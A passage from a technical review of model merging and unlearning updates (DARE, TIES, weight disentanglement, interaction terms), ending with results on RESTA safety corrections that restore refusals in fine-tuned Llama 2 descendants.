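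√(2·log(2/γ)) · √(p/(1 − p)·Σcⱼ²)

with probability at least 1 − γ. The second square root is the standard deviation derived above, so the error grows with both the drop rate and the size of the contributions.

Their remedy is to rescale by less. At p = 0.99, the standard rule multiplies each surviving weight change by 100 to keep the expected change equal to the original. This lowered a BERT model's accuracy at judging sentiment from 90.25 to 51.00 per cent, close to guessing. Choosing a smaller multiplier on validation data raised accuracy to 85.64 per cent. The best multiplier for this task was about 30, which reduced the noise but also cut the expected change to 30 per cent of the original.

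Tolerance of dropped weight changes also varies between models of modest size. *Dynamic Base Model Shift for Delta Compression* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied DARE to three kinds of fine-tuned model, averaging scores over seven tasks for GPT-2 and eight for the other two.

| Model | Before dropping | p = 0.95 | p = 0.98 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.94 | 72.42 | 63.90 | 61.29 | – |
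| RoBERTa | 85.56 | 83.00 | 74.36 | 67.85 | 44.50 |
| Flan-T5 | 86.37 | – | – | 85.58 | 84.00 |

The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. With 95 per cent of its weight changes dropped, GPT-2 judged whether sentences were grammatical almost as well as before (76.61 against 76.80), but its score on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 82.00 to 44.76. RoBERTa's scores collapsed first on MNLI and a test of duplicate questions. The weight changes for these two tasks were more than five times as large as any of the others when measured along the average direction of all eight changes, which is consistent with the size limit.

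### The Unified View critique

Yu and colleagues attribute DARE's success to keeping each layer's expected output unchanged. In *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), who include two of DARE's inventors, object that random dropping is sufficient for this success but not necessary. They look at the model's loss instead. For small edits, the effect of changing an entry δᵢ depends on gᵢ, the product of δᵢ and the slope of the loss at that weight. Let G be the sum of these products. Dropping a share p of the entries takes away about pG, and enlarging the remaining entries adds about pG back, so the loss stays roughly the same. This cancellation only requires the choice of entries to be unrelated to the products gᵢ.

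They first generalised DARE by multiplying the selected entries by a number k instead of zero, and the others by (1 − kp)/(1 − p) to compensate. Llama 3 8B kept most of its performance at moderate settings, even with a negative k, which reverses the signs of the selected entries. The flipping experiment in the TIES paper, which seems to contradict this result, didn't compensate for the flips. Flipping entries with probability p shrinks their expected value to (1 − 2p)δ, which is zero at p = 0.5, so part of the collapse may have come from this shrinkage rather than from wrong signs.

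Tang and colleagues then replaced the random choice with two fixed rules and tested the model on GSM8K. One rule multiplied negative entries by k and positive entries by the compensating factor. The other assigned the same factors by the sign of the product gᵢ.

| How entries were selected | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 | k = 1.1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 76.35 | 76.19 | 75.89 | 75.59 |
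| By sign of the entry | 74.15 | 76.04 | 75.59 | 74.83 |
| By sign of the product | 0.0 | 26.76 | 0.15 | 0.0 |

Selecting by the sign of the entry did little harm, so the choice doesn't have to be random, but selecting by the product destroyed the skill. Tang and colleagues conclude that randomness with respect to the product is necessary and sufficient.

The experiment supports the objection better than it supports this conclusion. DARE's mask is always unrelated to the products, yet DARE fails when the entries or the drop rate are large. The argument from the loss doesn't predict these failures because it replaces each sum with its expected value, which leaves out the noise. The last result for k = 1.1 is also hard to explain with this argument. Enlarging the negative products and shrinking the positive ones should lower the loss, at least for a small edit, but the score fell almost to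 zero.

### Thinning τ and u together

Suppose the owner applies DARE to τ and u independently, both at p = 0.9. The two changes then overlap on only 1 per cent of parameters, but every remaining entry is ten times larger. The table shows one parameter from the earlier TIES example, where τ is +2 and u is −3 (in thousandths).

| What survives | Probability | Combined change | Share of the expected value |
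|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.01 | +20 − 30 = −10 | −0.1 |
| Only τ | 0.09 | +20 | +1.8 |
| Only u | 0.09 | −30 | −2.7 |
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to −1, the same as plain addition. DARE makes the sign conflict rare at this parameter, but the two changes still oppose each other. If u opposes τ at many of the weights that feed one neuron, the enlarged changes that survive dropping are now at different weights, but they still cancel when the neuron adds up its inputs.

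A curved score doesn't alter this much at first. The leading term for cancellation was τᵀHu, and because the two masks are independent, its expected value after thinning is still τᵀHu. What DARE does add, on average, is

½ · p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ(τᵢ² + uᵢ²)

where H now holds the second derivatives of whichever score the owner is measuring. If that score is the loss on the descendant's task and fine-tuning has brought it near a minimum, the Hᵢᵢ will mostly be positive, so the noise raises the loss. Larger changes could behave differently. Many neurons respond only when their input passes a threshold, and a tenfold survivor may push an input across a threshold that the original entry would not have reached. This could weaken the interference or make it worse, and the expected weights can't tell the owner which.

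Independent masks also change what TIES does afterwards. At p = 0.9, TIES has to settle signs on only the 1 per cent of parameters where both changes survive. Elsewhere it keeps whichever change survived, if any. In the example, TIES by itself returns −3, but after DARE it returns −1.2 on average, close to the plain sum. This may partly explain why TIES gained more from DARE in the merging experiments. Yu and colleagues give another reason, which is that after DARE, trimming mostly removes entries that are already zero.

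The owner doesn't have to thin both changes. Thinning the fine-tuning change τ puts the descendant's skill at risk, and since τ is already in the model, the only reason to thin it would be to avoid collisions. Thinning the forgetting update u puts the forgetting at risk. It also changes some of the descendant's weights much more. Where τ was −7 and u was +1.5, plain addition gave −5.5. If that entry of u survives at p = 0.9, it becomes +15 and the sum is +8, which reverses the fine-tuning change. The developer might still want to thin u to publish a smaller file. Deng and colleagues shrank a BERT weight change from 417.7 to 11.4 megabytes by dropping 99 per cent of it.

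### Whether forgetting updates are redundant

The evidence that DARE can discard most of a weight change comes mostly from models that learned a skill. There is less evidence for forgetting updates, and it is less direct.

*CATA* shows that some forgetting updates can lose most of their entries and still work. It made each update by negation and kept only the largest 30 per cent of entries, which was enough to drive the accuracy of CLIP models on the forgotten image classes close to zero. However, *CATA* discarded the smallest entries, whereas DARE would discard entries regardless of size.

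Two comparisons of ways to merge forgetting updates include random dropping. In *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged 50 updates, each meant to remove a different group of people's records from a model that reads images and text. The updates were *adapters*, compact matrices that together produce a weight change. The table shows accuracy on questions about document images; lower is better for the forgotten records and higher is better for the retained ones.

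| Method | Qwen2-VL, forgotten | Qwen2-VL, retained | LLaVA, forgotten | LLaVA, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 89.0 | 88.6 | 67.4 | 68.0 |
| Plain addition | 42.8 | 76.5 | 45.6 | 35.2 |
| TIES | 39.5 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 36.9 |
| DARE | 36.7 | 80.1 | 42.2 | 37.5 |

DARE did slightly better than the other two on both counts, so some random dropping is compatible with forgetting. But this merge combines 50 updates that all promote forgetting, and Wang and colleagues found that an update made for one group of records often helped to suppress another. The other updates can therefore compensate when one loses entries. A descendant's owner has only a single u, and a τ that may oppose it.

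The other comparison, in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), merged only two adapters, one that forgot too much and one that forgot too little, both trained on the same 7-billion-parameter model. DARE raised the overall score of a linear combination from 0.244 to 0.440 but lowered that of TIES from 0.806 to 0.561. The score averages forgetting and retention on the task, general knowledge, and resistance to an attack that guesses whether a text was in the training data, so it can't show whether DARE weakened the forgetting or damaged something else.

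Wang and colleagues found that six directions per layer held 89.6 per cent of an update's squared size on average. Keeping only those six and shrinking unusually large rows made the merged model forget more than adding the updates directly. The developer can therefore remove much of these updates, but random dropping doesn't pick out the unneeded directions. The updates were also very uneven. After Wang and colleagues had rewritten them in a shared set of coordinates, the largest row was 12.9 times the median. If the original weights are similarly uneven, DARE's noise will be greatest in the few neurons that the update changes most.

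*Stable Forgetting* (2025) describes uncontrolled weight growth under a common unlearning method that lowers the likelihood of the forget set while training on retained data. An update made this way could also exceed DARE's size limit, even if the descendant's own fine-tuning change is small.

None of these experiments measures recall after a single forgetting update as the drop rate rises. Such a test would also have to track ordinary skills, because enough noise will lower recall by breaking the model. If the forgetting did weaken, the owner would struggle to apply the remedy Deng and colleagues propose. They choose the multiplier using validation labels or by comparing outputs on a batch of ordinary text. Neither method tests whether the model still recalls the forget set, which the owner doesn't have.

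## When opposite signs do no harm, and when harm needs no opposite signs

A count of sign conflicts can predict damage only if pushing a parameter in opposite directions makes the model behave worse. But a weight affects the output only through the input it multiplies, and comparing τ and u entry by entry leaves out the inputs. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, however, calls sign conflicts "perhaps the most pernicious form of parameter interference".

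### Two examples with two weights

A linear layer with one output and two weights, w₁ and w₂, returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). Changing the weights by (a, b) therefore changes the output by ax₁ + bx₂, whatever the starting weights were.

In example A, τ = (1, 1) and u = (−1, 1). The descendant's task uses the input (1, 1) and the forget set uses (1, −1). In example B, τ = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), and the task input is again (1, 1).

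| | Overlaps | Sign conflicts | Task output: effect of τ | Task output: effect of u | Forget output: effect of τ | Forget output: effect of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 2 | 1 | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Example B | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | – | – |

Half the weights conflict in A, yet u doesn't change the task output and τ doesn't change the forget output. In B the two changes share no parameter, but u changes the task output by 1. If fine-tuning had brought that output to the right value, u makes it wrong. The cosine similarity of τ and u is zero in both examples, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

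Plain addition preserves both effects in A in full, but resolving the sign conflict would remove one of them. Suppose u is slightly smaller in magnitude than τ, at (−0.9, 0.9). Without trimming, TIES keeps +1 for the first weight and averages the second to 0.95. The task output still moves by 1.95, but the forget output moves by +0.05 instead of the intended −1.8, so the forgetting is lost. If u is slightly larger, at (−1.1, 1.1), TIES keeps −1.1 for the first weight, and the task output moves by −0.05 instead of +2.

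In a larger layer, let T and U be the matrices of changes that τ and u make to the weights. For an input x, the two updates change the layer's output by Tx + Ux, so u has little effect on the task if Ux is close to zero for the inputs that the layer receives on that task. Interference therefore depends on whether the two changes act on the same input directions, which is also why some merging methods project one change away from the directions that the other relies on.

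*Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025) gives a similar account of ordinary merging. It attributes conflict to the interference acting on the input, and predicts more conflict when the tasks' inputs overlap. Images from different collections have less in common than texts do, which would explain why merged vision models recover most of their specialists' performance while merged language models fall further short. A law firm's contract questions and a legal textbook share many phrases, so an update that makes the model forget the textbook will probably act on directions that the contract skill also uses.

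### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard named the desired property *weight disentanglement* in 2023. Following the definition in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026), a model f is disentangled at θ₀ if, for any coefficients αₜ on the task vectors τₜ,

f(x; θ₀ + Σₜ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ) when x belongs to task i

f(x; θ₀ + Σₜ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks

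Under the definition, each vector changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. If τ and u meet it, damage is zero because f(x; θ₀ + τ + u) = f(x; θ₀ + τ) on every task input. Cancellation is also zero because τ has no effect on forget inputs, with or without u.

The definition assumes that no input belongs to both tasks. If a contract question's answer came from the textbook, the model would have to give both the descendant's answer and the unlearned model's answer. So disentanglement is an ideal for skills unrelated to the forget set, and it can't hold where forgetting means losing part of a skill.

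The thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) argues that task arithmetic requires only disentanglement, and that a model can satisfy this condition without being linear in its weights. For CLIP, it finds that disentanglement error is small only close to the base weights. This fits what Ilharco and colleagues found earlier, that vectors from models fine-tuned at high learning rates combine less well. A heavily fine-tuned descendant may already be outside this region before anyone adds u.

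The *disentanglement error* measures the failure for two vectors:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σₜ E[dist(f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))]

Each expectation is taken over the inputs of task t. For a classifier, dist is 1 if the two models give different labels and 0 otherwise. When the vectors are τ and u and both coefficients are 1, one term is the share of task inputs on which the update changes the descendant's answer. The owner can measure this share without labels, though some of the changed answers may be corrections. Measuring the other term requires forget inputs, which the developer has, and τ, which the owner has.

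Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, derive a simpler condition for small changes. Let J(x) be the gradient of the model's output with respect to the weights at θ₀. To first order,

f(x; θ₀ + τ + u) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τᵀJ(x) + uᵀJ(x)

The two changes are then disentangled if uᵀJ(x) = 0 on task inputs and τᵀJ(x) = 0 on forget inputs. Each condition involves only one of the changes, so neither depends on how τ compares with u. In the two-weight layer, J(x) is x, so example A meets both conditions and example B fails the condition on u.

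Yoshida and colleagues turned this into a measure, the average squared size of the two products, and tested it on all 28 pairs from eight image tasks. Pairs with a larger value kept less accuracy after addition, with correlations of −0.80, −0.84 and −0.61 for three sizes of CLIP. These models were *linearized*, which makes their output a linear function of the weights, so the theory suits them better than it suits ordinary fine-tuned models. The plots include vectors trained with and without a penalty on the measure, and the difference between these two groups may account for part of the correlation.

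The penalty needs inputs from the other task but no labels. For two collections of aerial and satellite images, it cut the measure from 10.1 to 1.7. A developer could train u with the same penalty if they had some inputs typical of the descendant's task, but a developer with thousands of unknown descendants won't have them. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) replaces the other tasks' data with a compact approximation of curvature. In its tests on an image model, the error stayed near zero when both vectors had the same coefficient, and most of the remaining error appeared at coefficients above 1. A descendant's owner might be able to send the developer such an approximation instead of private documents, although it could reveal something about the documents.

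*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* proves that, in the linear approximation, disentanglement follows if the base model uses separate internal features for the two tasks. Training on one task then hardly moves the weights of features it doesn't use, and the features it does use don't influence the other task's output. Under this condition τ and u would barely overlap. They don't overlap in Example B either, but there the task input passes through both weights. Lack of overlap is therefore reassuring only if the task's output also doesn't depend on the weights that u changes.

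### The second-order interaction term

A disentangled update has no effect on the descendant's task. It's a weaker requirement that u should have the same effect on the descendant as on the base, and Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, isolate any difference with an exact identity. For a loss L, define the *interaction*

I = L(θ₀ + τ + u) − L(θ₀ + τ) − L(θ₀ + u) + L(θ₀)

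The change in the loss L from adding both vectors is the change from τ alone, plus the change from u alone, plus I. If the recall score F replaces L, I equals the cancellation.

For small changes, I is about τᵀHu, the same term as for cancellation. To see why, let g be the vector of first derivatives of L at θ₀ and H the matrix of second derivatives there. Adding u to the base changes the loss by about gᵀu + ½uᵀHu. At the descendant the slope has become about g + Hτ, so the same u changes the loss by about (g + Hτ)ᵀu + ½uᵀHu. Subtracting the first from the second gives

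I ≈ τᵀHu

Written out entry by entry, this is

τᵀHu = Σᵢ Hᵢᵢτᵢuᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼτᵢuⱼ

Only the first sum depends on whether τ and u change the same parameters and whether those changes have the same sign. Counting sign conflicts gives every term in that sum equal weight and leaves out the second sum, where a parameter changed only by τ interacts with a different parameter changed only by u.

For the two-weight layer with squared error, Hᵢⱼ is the product xᵢxⱼ. In example A, the first sum is 1·(−1) + 1·1 and the second is 1·1 + 1·(−1), so the interaction on the task is zero. In example B, the first sum is zero and the second is 1. If inputs to a layer were uncorrelated and equally large on average, H would be a multiple of the identity matrix for this loss. The interaction would then depend only on the products τᵢuᵢ, and sign conflicts would be informative, at least when weighted by size.

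Even so, a negative product doesn't mean damage. Suppose a single weight starts at 0, its best value for the task is 1, and the loss is half the squared distance from 1. Fine-tuning moves it to 1, so τ = 1. An update of −0.5 has the opposite sign and raises the descendant's loss from 0 to 0.125. An update of +0.5 has the same sign and raises the loss by the same amount, because the weight overshoots. The interaction is −0.5 in the first case and +0.5 in the second only because the first update makes the base model worse and the second makes it better.

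This holds more generally when fine-tuning has reached a minimum of the task loss. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) expands the loss around the fine-tuned model, where the slope is then zero. For an added u, the expansion gives

L(θ₀ + τ + u) − L(θ₀ + τ) ≈ ½uᵀH′u

where H′ holds the second derivatives at the descendant. Reversing every sign in u leaves this value unchanged, so the leading term of the damage doesn't depend on whether u agrees with τ. By the same formula, multiplying an entry of τ by −1, as the sign-flipping test for TIES did, should hurt about as much as tripling it.

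Fine-tuning often stops before it reaches a minimum. The loss would then keep falling further along τ, so an update that opposes τ will usually leave the loss higher than one that agrees with it. If the owner scales the update u by s, any effect of the remaining slope grows in proportion to s, while the curvature term grows with s². *AdaRank* (2025) separates the same first- and second-order terms when it measures how components of task vectors affect the loss.

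The approximation I ≈ τᵀHu can break in several ways. The exact interaction is the average of τᵀHu over the parallelogram whose corners are the four models, with H recalculated at each point. If H changes by at most M per unit of distance, the error is at most

½M·‖τ‖·‖u‖·(‖τ‖ + ‖u‖)

Halving both changes therefore divides the main term by four and this bound by eight. *HyperFix* (2026) uses the same kind of smoothness assumption to argue that higher-order interactions fade quickly for small task vectors. An owner can shrink u, but shrinking τ would weaken the descendant's skill.

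The estimate τᵀHu can miss an interaction entirely. Suppose the output is a·b·c·x, a chain of three weights that are all zero in the base. If τ sets a and b to 1 and u sets c to 1, neither update changes the output alone, but together they change it from 0 to x. The estimate is still zero, because every second derivative of the output is zero at the base.

The score also has to be smooth. Accuracy jumps when an answer flips from right to wrong, so its derivatives are zero or undefined. Ji and colleagues limit their analysis to smooth losses for this reason, and an owner would have to use a measure such as the average log-probability of the correct answers instead. A small predicted interaction on that loss doesn't guarantee that accuracy will stay the same.

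### Small weight changes with large effects

An update that is small compared with the model can still change the model's behaviour a great deal. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, give the example of a model that returns a·b·x. Changing b by δ moves the weights by |δ| but moves the output by |aδx|, which can be arbitrarily large if a is large.

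They also tested five image classifiers by flipping the signs of random weights in the first layer. The change never exceeded 2 per cent of the norm of the model's weights.

| Model | Loss of accuracy (%) | Predictions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 11.90 | 23.58 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 15.34 | 30.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.52 | 34.08 |
| RepVGG-A2 | 71.40 | 94.22 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 81.86 | 99.14 |

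Errors in the first layer reach every later layer, which may explain much of this sensitivity. A forgetting update is also less arbitrary than random flips, because most developers train it to preserve the model's behavior on retained text. The random vectors that Ilharco and colleagues added to CLIP lowered ImageNet accuracy by only a few points. The norm of u alone doesn't show whether an update is more like those vectors or more like the sign flips.

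Depth can magnify small changes too. Alkhatib and colleagues cite a bound by Bernstein and colleagues (2020) on how far a multilayer network's output can move. It contains the factor

(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)…(1 + r_L) − 1

where r_k is the relative change in layer k. With 16 layers and a 2 per cent change in each, this comes to about 37 per cent, and the bound multiplies it by a second factor that depends on how unevenly the layers stretch their inputs. It is an upper limit, but Bernstein and colleagues also found that the actual change in a 16-layer network grew almost exponentially with the size of the perturbation.

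A large u with many sign conflicts may still not affect the descendant's performance on its task. The weights of a large network can move in many directions without changing any activation on the test data, so two models can be far apart in weights and behave identically. Alkhatib and colleagues give this as a reason to judge unlearning by a model's outputs instead of by its distance from a retrained model's weights.

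### When adding and subtracting provably work

Linear approximations explain little about how the relation between two tasks shapes their vectors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* for a nonlinear transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task has a yes or no answer that depends on whether a pattern μ or its opposite −μ appears more often in the input. The other tokens are irrelevant. The correlation between two tasks is α = μ₁ᵀμ₂, which is positive for *aligned* tasks, zero for unrelated ones and negative for *contradictory* ones.

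The edited model has weights θ₀ + Δ₁ + λΔ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two task vectors. A positive λ adds the second skill and a negative λ subtracts it. Li and colleagues prove the following for a wide enough network trained with large enough batches for enough steps.

| Relation between tasks | Keeping both skills | Keeping task 1 and failing task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned (α > 0) | Works if λ ≥ 1 − α + β | Works only if α is clearly below 1, with λ at zero or slightly above |
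| Unrelated (α = 0) | Works if λ ≥ 1 + β | Works for λ ≤ 0 |
| Contradictory (α < 0) | No suitable λ | Works for a range of negative λ |

When the removal works, the error on task 1 is at most a small training error plus |λ|·β, where β is a small constant. This guarantee therefore weakens as |λ| grows.

The main limitation here is that the starting model has random weights, so it has never learned task 2. For unrelated tasks, subtracting nothing (λ = 0) already counts as successful unlearning. The theorem mainly guarantees that subtracting a vector doesn't harm task 1. It doesn't show that subtraction removes what a base model learned during its original training.

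Li and colleagues checked the pattern on a vision transformer that classified coloured digits as odd or even. In task 1, 95 per cent of odd digits were red and 95 per cent of even digits were green. They varied the link between colour and parity in task 2 and chose the λ that best separated the two accuracies.

| Relation | Measured correlation | Best λ for unlearning | Task 1 accuracy (%) | Task 2 accuracy (%) |
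|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.164 | −0.6 | 95.02 | 50.34 |
| Aligned | 0.891 | 0.0 | 95.20 | 90.51 |
| Contradictory | −0.849 | −1.0 | 94.21 | 4.97 |

For unrelated tasks, subtraction reduced accuracy on task 2 to chance and barely changed it on task 1. For aligned tasks, the best choice was to subtract nothing. The 4.97 per cent accuracy in the contradictory case is a doubtful success, because reversing the model's answers would make them right 95 per cent of the time.

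Opposite signs do matter in the aligned case. If the forget set resembles the descendant's task, the forget set's task vector tends to point the same way as τ, so a forgetting update that negates this vector tends to point against τ. Both changes act on the same input pattern, so they oppose each other in behaviour as well as in the weights.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the first two *Harry Potter* novels and *Pride and Prejudice* together. They also fine-tuned the original model on the first *Harry Potter* novel alone and subtracted the resulting weight change from the three-book model. They scored continuations of each book by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the original text. The last column gives results for the same experiment with LoRA, a common kind of adapter.

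| Book | Correlation with the first novel | Score before | Score after | Drop (%) | Drop with LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter* 1 | – | 0.221 | 0.139 | 37.2 | 35.5 |
| *Harry Potter* 2 | 0.498 | 0.230 | 0.150 | 34.7 | 24.1 |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.239 | 0.198 | 0.168 | 15.1 | 13.8 |

Only the first *Harry Potter* novel was targeted, but the second lost almost as much. Some of that loss might be entailed, because a model that had never seen the first novel would know less about the characters in the second. That explanation is less plausible for *Pride and Prejudice*, so its 15 per cent drop looks more like collateral loss.

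This design has the form θ₀ + τ + u, where u is computed on the base and added to a model fine-tuned separately. But here the model learned the text to be forgotten through τ, whereas a descendant's owner wants to remove something the base already knew. The results for the other two books are therefore better evidence about damage than the first novel's result is about cancellation. The scores are also low from the start, so they reflect the style and content of the continuations more than verbatim recall.

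The correlations come from comparing the fine-tuned models' outputs. They ranked the two bystander books correctly, but two books are too few to show that the measure predicts damage in general.

### Weight comparisons as predictors of failed merges

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale whether comparing weights predicts failure. They merged models eight at a time, using 64 public adapters for Mistral-7B and another 64 models fine-tuned on eight language tasks. Four measures of parameter conflict, including the rate of sign disagreement and cosine similarity, barely correlated with the loss after merging. Incompatibility between the models' hidden states (the internal activations they compute from an input) correlated strongly with it.

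The task also mattered more than the merging method. Averaging eight versions of Qwen2.5-7B lowered accuracy at judging sentiment from 96.0 to 94.5 per cent, and accuracy on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, from 78.9 to 19.7 per cent. Merging them with TIES instead gave 94.4 and 16.9. WNLI has only two possible answers, so scores this low suggest a systematic error or a broken answer format more than simple loss of knowledge.

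This is weaker evidence against sign conflicts than it looks. Cao and colleagues counted disagreements over all parameters, however small the changes, so nearly every pair of unrelated vectors would score close to 50 per cent by chance, and a measure that varies so little can't correlate strongly with anything. A count restricted to large entries, or weighted by how sensitive each task is to them, might do better. For models trained by reinforcement learning, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) resolves sign conflicts by keeping the change whose task is more sensitive, because voting by sign worked poorly on such sparse updates.

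Cao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the distortion of hidden states, but only for convex merges, which are weighted averages with non-negative weights. The sum θ₀ + τ + u isn't a convex merge because it equals the descendant plus the unlearned base minus the original base, which gives the original base a negative weight.

*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach and uses disagreement between task vectors as a proxy for interference. Its main measure, the coherence ratio, has a correlation of 0.998 with sign agreement across layers. Both quantities are computed from the weights, so the correlation is not evidence about test scores. The paper also notes that two identical vectors have zero interference by its definition, however harmful their shared change may be. Example B has the same problem because its harm comes from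 two changes that push the output the same way.

Measuring interference at the output isn't automatically better. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports that output-side measurements don't track merge collapse. It also cites work showing that merging can disrupt how a model handles instruction formats, which would lower a test score even if the model kept the underlying skill.

Ji and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, though their vectors come from random perturbations of a model instead of fine-tuning. For each of seven tasks, they kept up to 50 perturbations that did at least as well as the base on that task, then merged pairs of perturbations from two different tasks. A merge succeeded if it beat the base on both tasks. Over 525 trials with five models, choosing pairs by their individual scores alone succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time. Also favouring pairs with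 low cosine similarity raised this to 50.5 per cent, and favouring pairs whose main directions overlapped little within each layer raised it to 53.1 per cent. They note that another study found that fine-tuned CLIP models merged better when some of these directions overlapped more. Even with the best selection rule, the merged model was worse than the base on at least one task in 17.1 per cent of trials, although each of those merges had beaten the base on both tasks on validation data.

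## Whether the added forgetting damages the descendant's skills

Weight comparisons and interaction terms only predict damage. Measuring it would require making a base language model forget something, adding the resulting update to several of its fine-tuned descendants by plain addition, TIES and DARE, and testing each descendant's own skill before and after. No published experiment appears to do this. McKinney and colleagues added forgetting updates to fine-tuned models but measured only recall.

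The closest evidence comes from *safety corrections*. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning often makes the models refuse less reliably, even when the new data are harmless. Several research groups have tried to restore refusals by computing one weight difference, c, on the base model and adding it to descendants. The corrected model has weights θ₀ + τ + s·c, the same sum as before with c in place of u.

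### How safety corrections differ from data deletion

Researchers usually make the safety correction c by training a copy of the base model to behave unsafely and then subtracting the resulting weight change, a method that resembles unlearning by negation. But a safety correction targets a behaviour, while a deletion request concerns particular training examples. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) treats removing the influence of specific examples as a separate problem and proposes calling it "untraining".

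A model can learn to refuse to help with fraud without getting worse at arithmetic, so nearly all the skill a descendant loses to a safety correction is an unnecessary side effect. After a deletion, some of the loss may be unavoidable, because the descendant's skill may have drawn on the deleted data.

The unwanted behaviour also has a different origin. The base model already refuses harmful requests, and it was fine-tuning that weakened the refusals. The designers of one such correction, RESTA, therefore write the fine-tuning change as

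τ = τ* − λc

where τ* is the change that fine-tuning should have made and λ is the amount of safety it removed by accident. Adding s·c gives θ₀ + τ* + (s − λ)c, which is the ideal descendant if s = λ. On this account the correction undoes part of τ, and some sign conflict between the two is exactly what the owner wants. A forgetting update has to remove something that the base model knew too, so it moves the weights to a place that neither the base nor the descendant has occupied. That may be riskier for the descendant's skill. The equation is an assumption about τ, however, and the fine-tuning may have weakened refusals in some other direction.

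Running an unlearning method on each descendant would be closer to data deletion, but the results wouldn't show what happens when an owner adds a fixed u. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers two linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. If their weights initially differ by Δ₀, then after t steps of the same unlearning procedure they differ by

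Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗΔ₀

where M depends on the forget inputs and the step size. Any part of the difference that lies along the forget inputs grows exponentially. Adding the same u to both models leaves the difference at Δ₀, so the two operations can have quite different side effects.

### RESTA on five descendants of Llama 2

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tested RESTA on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned the model separately on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on programming and on school mathematics, making five descendants with low-rank adapters and five with full fine-tuning. They made one correction for each fine-tuning method and applied it at half strength (s = 0.5) to all five descendants made with that method. In a second version, they first applied DARE to τ, with a drop rate of 0.3, but not to c.

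GPT-4 judged the answers to four sets of harmful questions. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over the five descendants.

| Questions | Base | Low-rank | + RESTA | + RESTA and DARE | Full | + RESTA | + RESTA and DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATQA | 2.18 | 33.57 | 13.22 | 12.17 | 22.16 | 4.68 | 4.34 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.53 | 18.21 | 5.85 | 5.44 | 10.60 | 1.54 | 2.16 |
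| AdversarialQA | 1.51 | 29.74 | 10.28 | 8.58 | 12.03 | 2.59 | 2.48 |
| DangerousQA | 1.51 | 7.83 | 2.46 | 1.41 | 4.84 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

The correction removed most of the unsafe answers in every row. CATQA is the least independent test, because Bhardwaj and colleagues used some of its questions to make the correction, but the other three sets gave similar results. Individual descendants differed somewhat from the averages. After the correction, the low-rank programming model still gave unsafe answers to 20.93 per cent of the CATQA questions, compared with 6.20 per cent for the Hindi model.

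Each descendant's skill was measured with one test from its own field. In COPA and its Chinese version, XCOPA, the model chooses the more likely of two causes or effects. Each question in the Hindi test, XNLI, has three possible answers.

| Descendant and test | Base | Low-rank | + RESTA | + RESTA and DARE | Full | + RESTA | + RESTA and DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, XCOPA | 61.40 | 65.00 | 64.20 | 63.00 | 65.80 | 65.80 | 65.20 |
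| Hindi, XNLI | 35.62 | 41.49 | 40.64 | 40.72 | 43.17 | 42.97 | 42.97 |
| English, COPA | 87.00 | 90.00 | 89.00 | 89.00 | 90.00 | 90.00 | 91.00 |
| Code, HumanEval | 11.59 | 15.85 | 14.63 | 15.24 | 18.29 | 17.68 | 16.46 |
| Mathematics, GSM8K | 22.74 | 26.38 | 26.38 | 25.47 | 31.39 | 31.84 | 32.83 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues report relative losses of skill that average 2.41 per cent for low-rank fine-tuning and 0.47 per cent for full fine-tuning. HumanEval accounts for most of both averages. Its score fell from 15.85 to 14.63 with low-rank fine-tuning and from 18.29 to 17.68 with full fine-tuning. The GSM8K score stayed at 26.38 with low-rank fine-tuning and rose slightly, from 31.39 to 31.84, with full fine-tuning.

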